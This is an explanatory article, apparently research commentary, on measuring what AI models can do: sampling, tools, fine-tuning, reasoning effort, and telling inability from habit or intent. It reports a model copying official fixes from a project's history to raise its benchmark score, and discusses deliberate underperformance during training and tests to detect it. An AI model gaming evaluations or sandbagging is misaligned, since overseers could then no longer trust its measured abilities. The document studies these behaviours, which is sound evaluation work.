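Repeated sampling works when the model's choice is partly random, so it can overcome a weak habit or an uncertain forecast. It works less well after training has made the choice nearly automatic. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of their trained models to match that of the original models. This slightly improved the trained models' results over many attempts, but the originals still did better.

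Tools help when a model avoids a route because it would fail on it. They can also reveal an ability that repeated attempts alone would not. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent that doesn't already know it must search for the director's name and then for the person. An agent limited to one search can't do this, however many times it tries. But tools can also hide an ability. If a model sends every multiplication to a calculator, its answers don't show how well it multiplies on its own, so researchers who want to measure that have to take the calculator away.

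Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can overcome a habit too strong for prompts or sampling, and it can teach a model to attempt problems even when it expects to fail. But it may also teach the skill that researchers want to measure. Success on quite different problems after training on a few examples suggests that the model already had the ability, whereas success after training on thousands of worked solutions to similar problems could come from the training itself.

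### What more reasoning effort changes

More reasoning effort should help most when a model stops early, as some seem to do on long puzzles. Sun and colleagues tested this on eight models and four sets of tasks. Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks in a computer terminal at high effort and 73 at the next level up, gaining five tasks and losing eight.

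Chance alone could produce losses like these, because each agent task ran only once at each level. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each task at either level. It will solve a task at the lower level and fail it at the higher one 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), or about 14 losses in 89 tasks, with about as many gains. Sun and colleagues therefore don't claim that more effort makes particular tasks harder. On a different coding test with four runs at each level, they still found losses, at rates comparable to chance.

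A single run at the highest setting is therefore a poor estimate of the best a model can do. On that second test, GPT-5.6 Sol could retry each task it failed. It solved 60 percent of the tasks when both runs used low effort, 77 percent when the first used low effort and the retry used extra-high, and 80 percent when both used extra-high. Sun and colleagues also asked models to pick the lowest effort level that would solve a task, and the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

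GPT-5.6 Sol also took different routes at different effort levels. In one set of 44 software problems, the project's stored history could contain the official fix. The model read that fix in 16 percent of the problems at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access.

| Effort | Solved with the history available | Solved without it |
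|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 of 44 | 26 of 44 |
| Extra high | 34 of 44 | 26 of 44 |

Without the history, the whole advantage of higher effort disappeared. Copying official fixes from the history had raised the score above what the model could reach by working out the fixes itself. Part of the drop could come from the $5 limit, if working out a fix costs more than copying one. The result also doesn't show that the model expected to fail without the official fix, since copying it may just have been the surest route it found.

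### Inability, habit or intent

The model in the first example would score 56 whatever the reason for its 30 blank answers. It might be unable to solve those problems, or it might have a trained habit of skipping problems that look like them. It might also have an internal forecast that it would get them wrong, or be underperforming on purpose.

Deliberate underperformance differs from error avoidance, in which a model turns away from problems it is likely to fail. A model that deliberately underperforms fails or skips problems it could solve, in order to affect what happens next. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models trained to hold back can do so during reinforcement learning, and that fine-tuning on examples quickly restored the ability they had withheld.

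Eliciting one sound solution shows that a model can solve a problem at least sometimes, but repeated failure doesn't prove that it can't. A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 2 percent, and a method that nobody tried might have worked.

To tell whether a model skips problems out of habit or because it expects to fail, researchers need evidence about which problems it skips. They could make the model attempt every problem, measure its success rate on each, and check whether those rates predict which problems it skips better than the problems' wording does. They could also adapt the test proposed for the calculator by teaching the model to solve some of the problems it skips and checking whether it then attempts them.

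Very low scores can also be informative. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers. A model that gets only five right must be using some information about which answers are correct. The score doesn't establish intent, though, because a model trained on wrong answers could score as low without intending to.

To find evidence of intent, researchers would have to keep the problems fixed and vary what the model believes will follow from its score. They would also need a comparison prompt that mentions the test in similar words but attaches no consequence to it, because wording alone can affect a model's answers. The evidence would be strongest if the model solved the 12 problems under the comparison prompt but failed them when a high score would lead to something it has been trained to avoid. If it solved them again once researchers suppressed its internal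 representation of that consequence, neither inability nor a fixed habit of skipping such problems would explain the low score.
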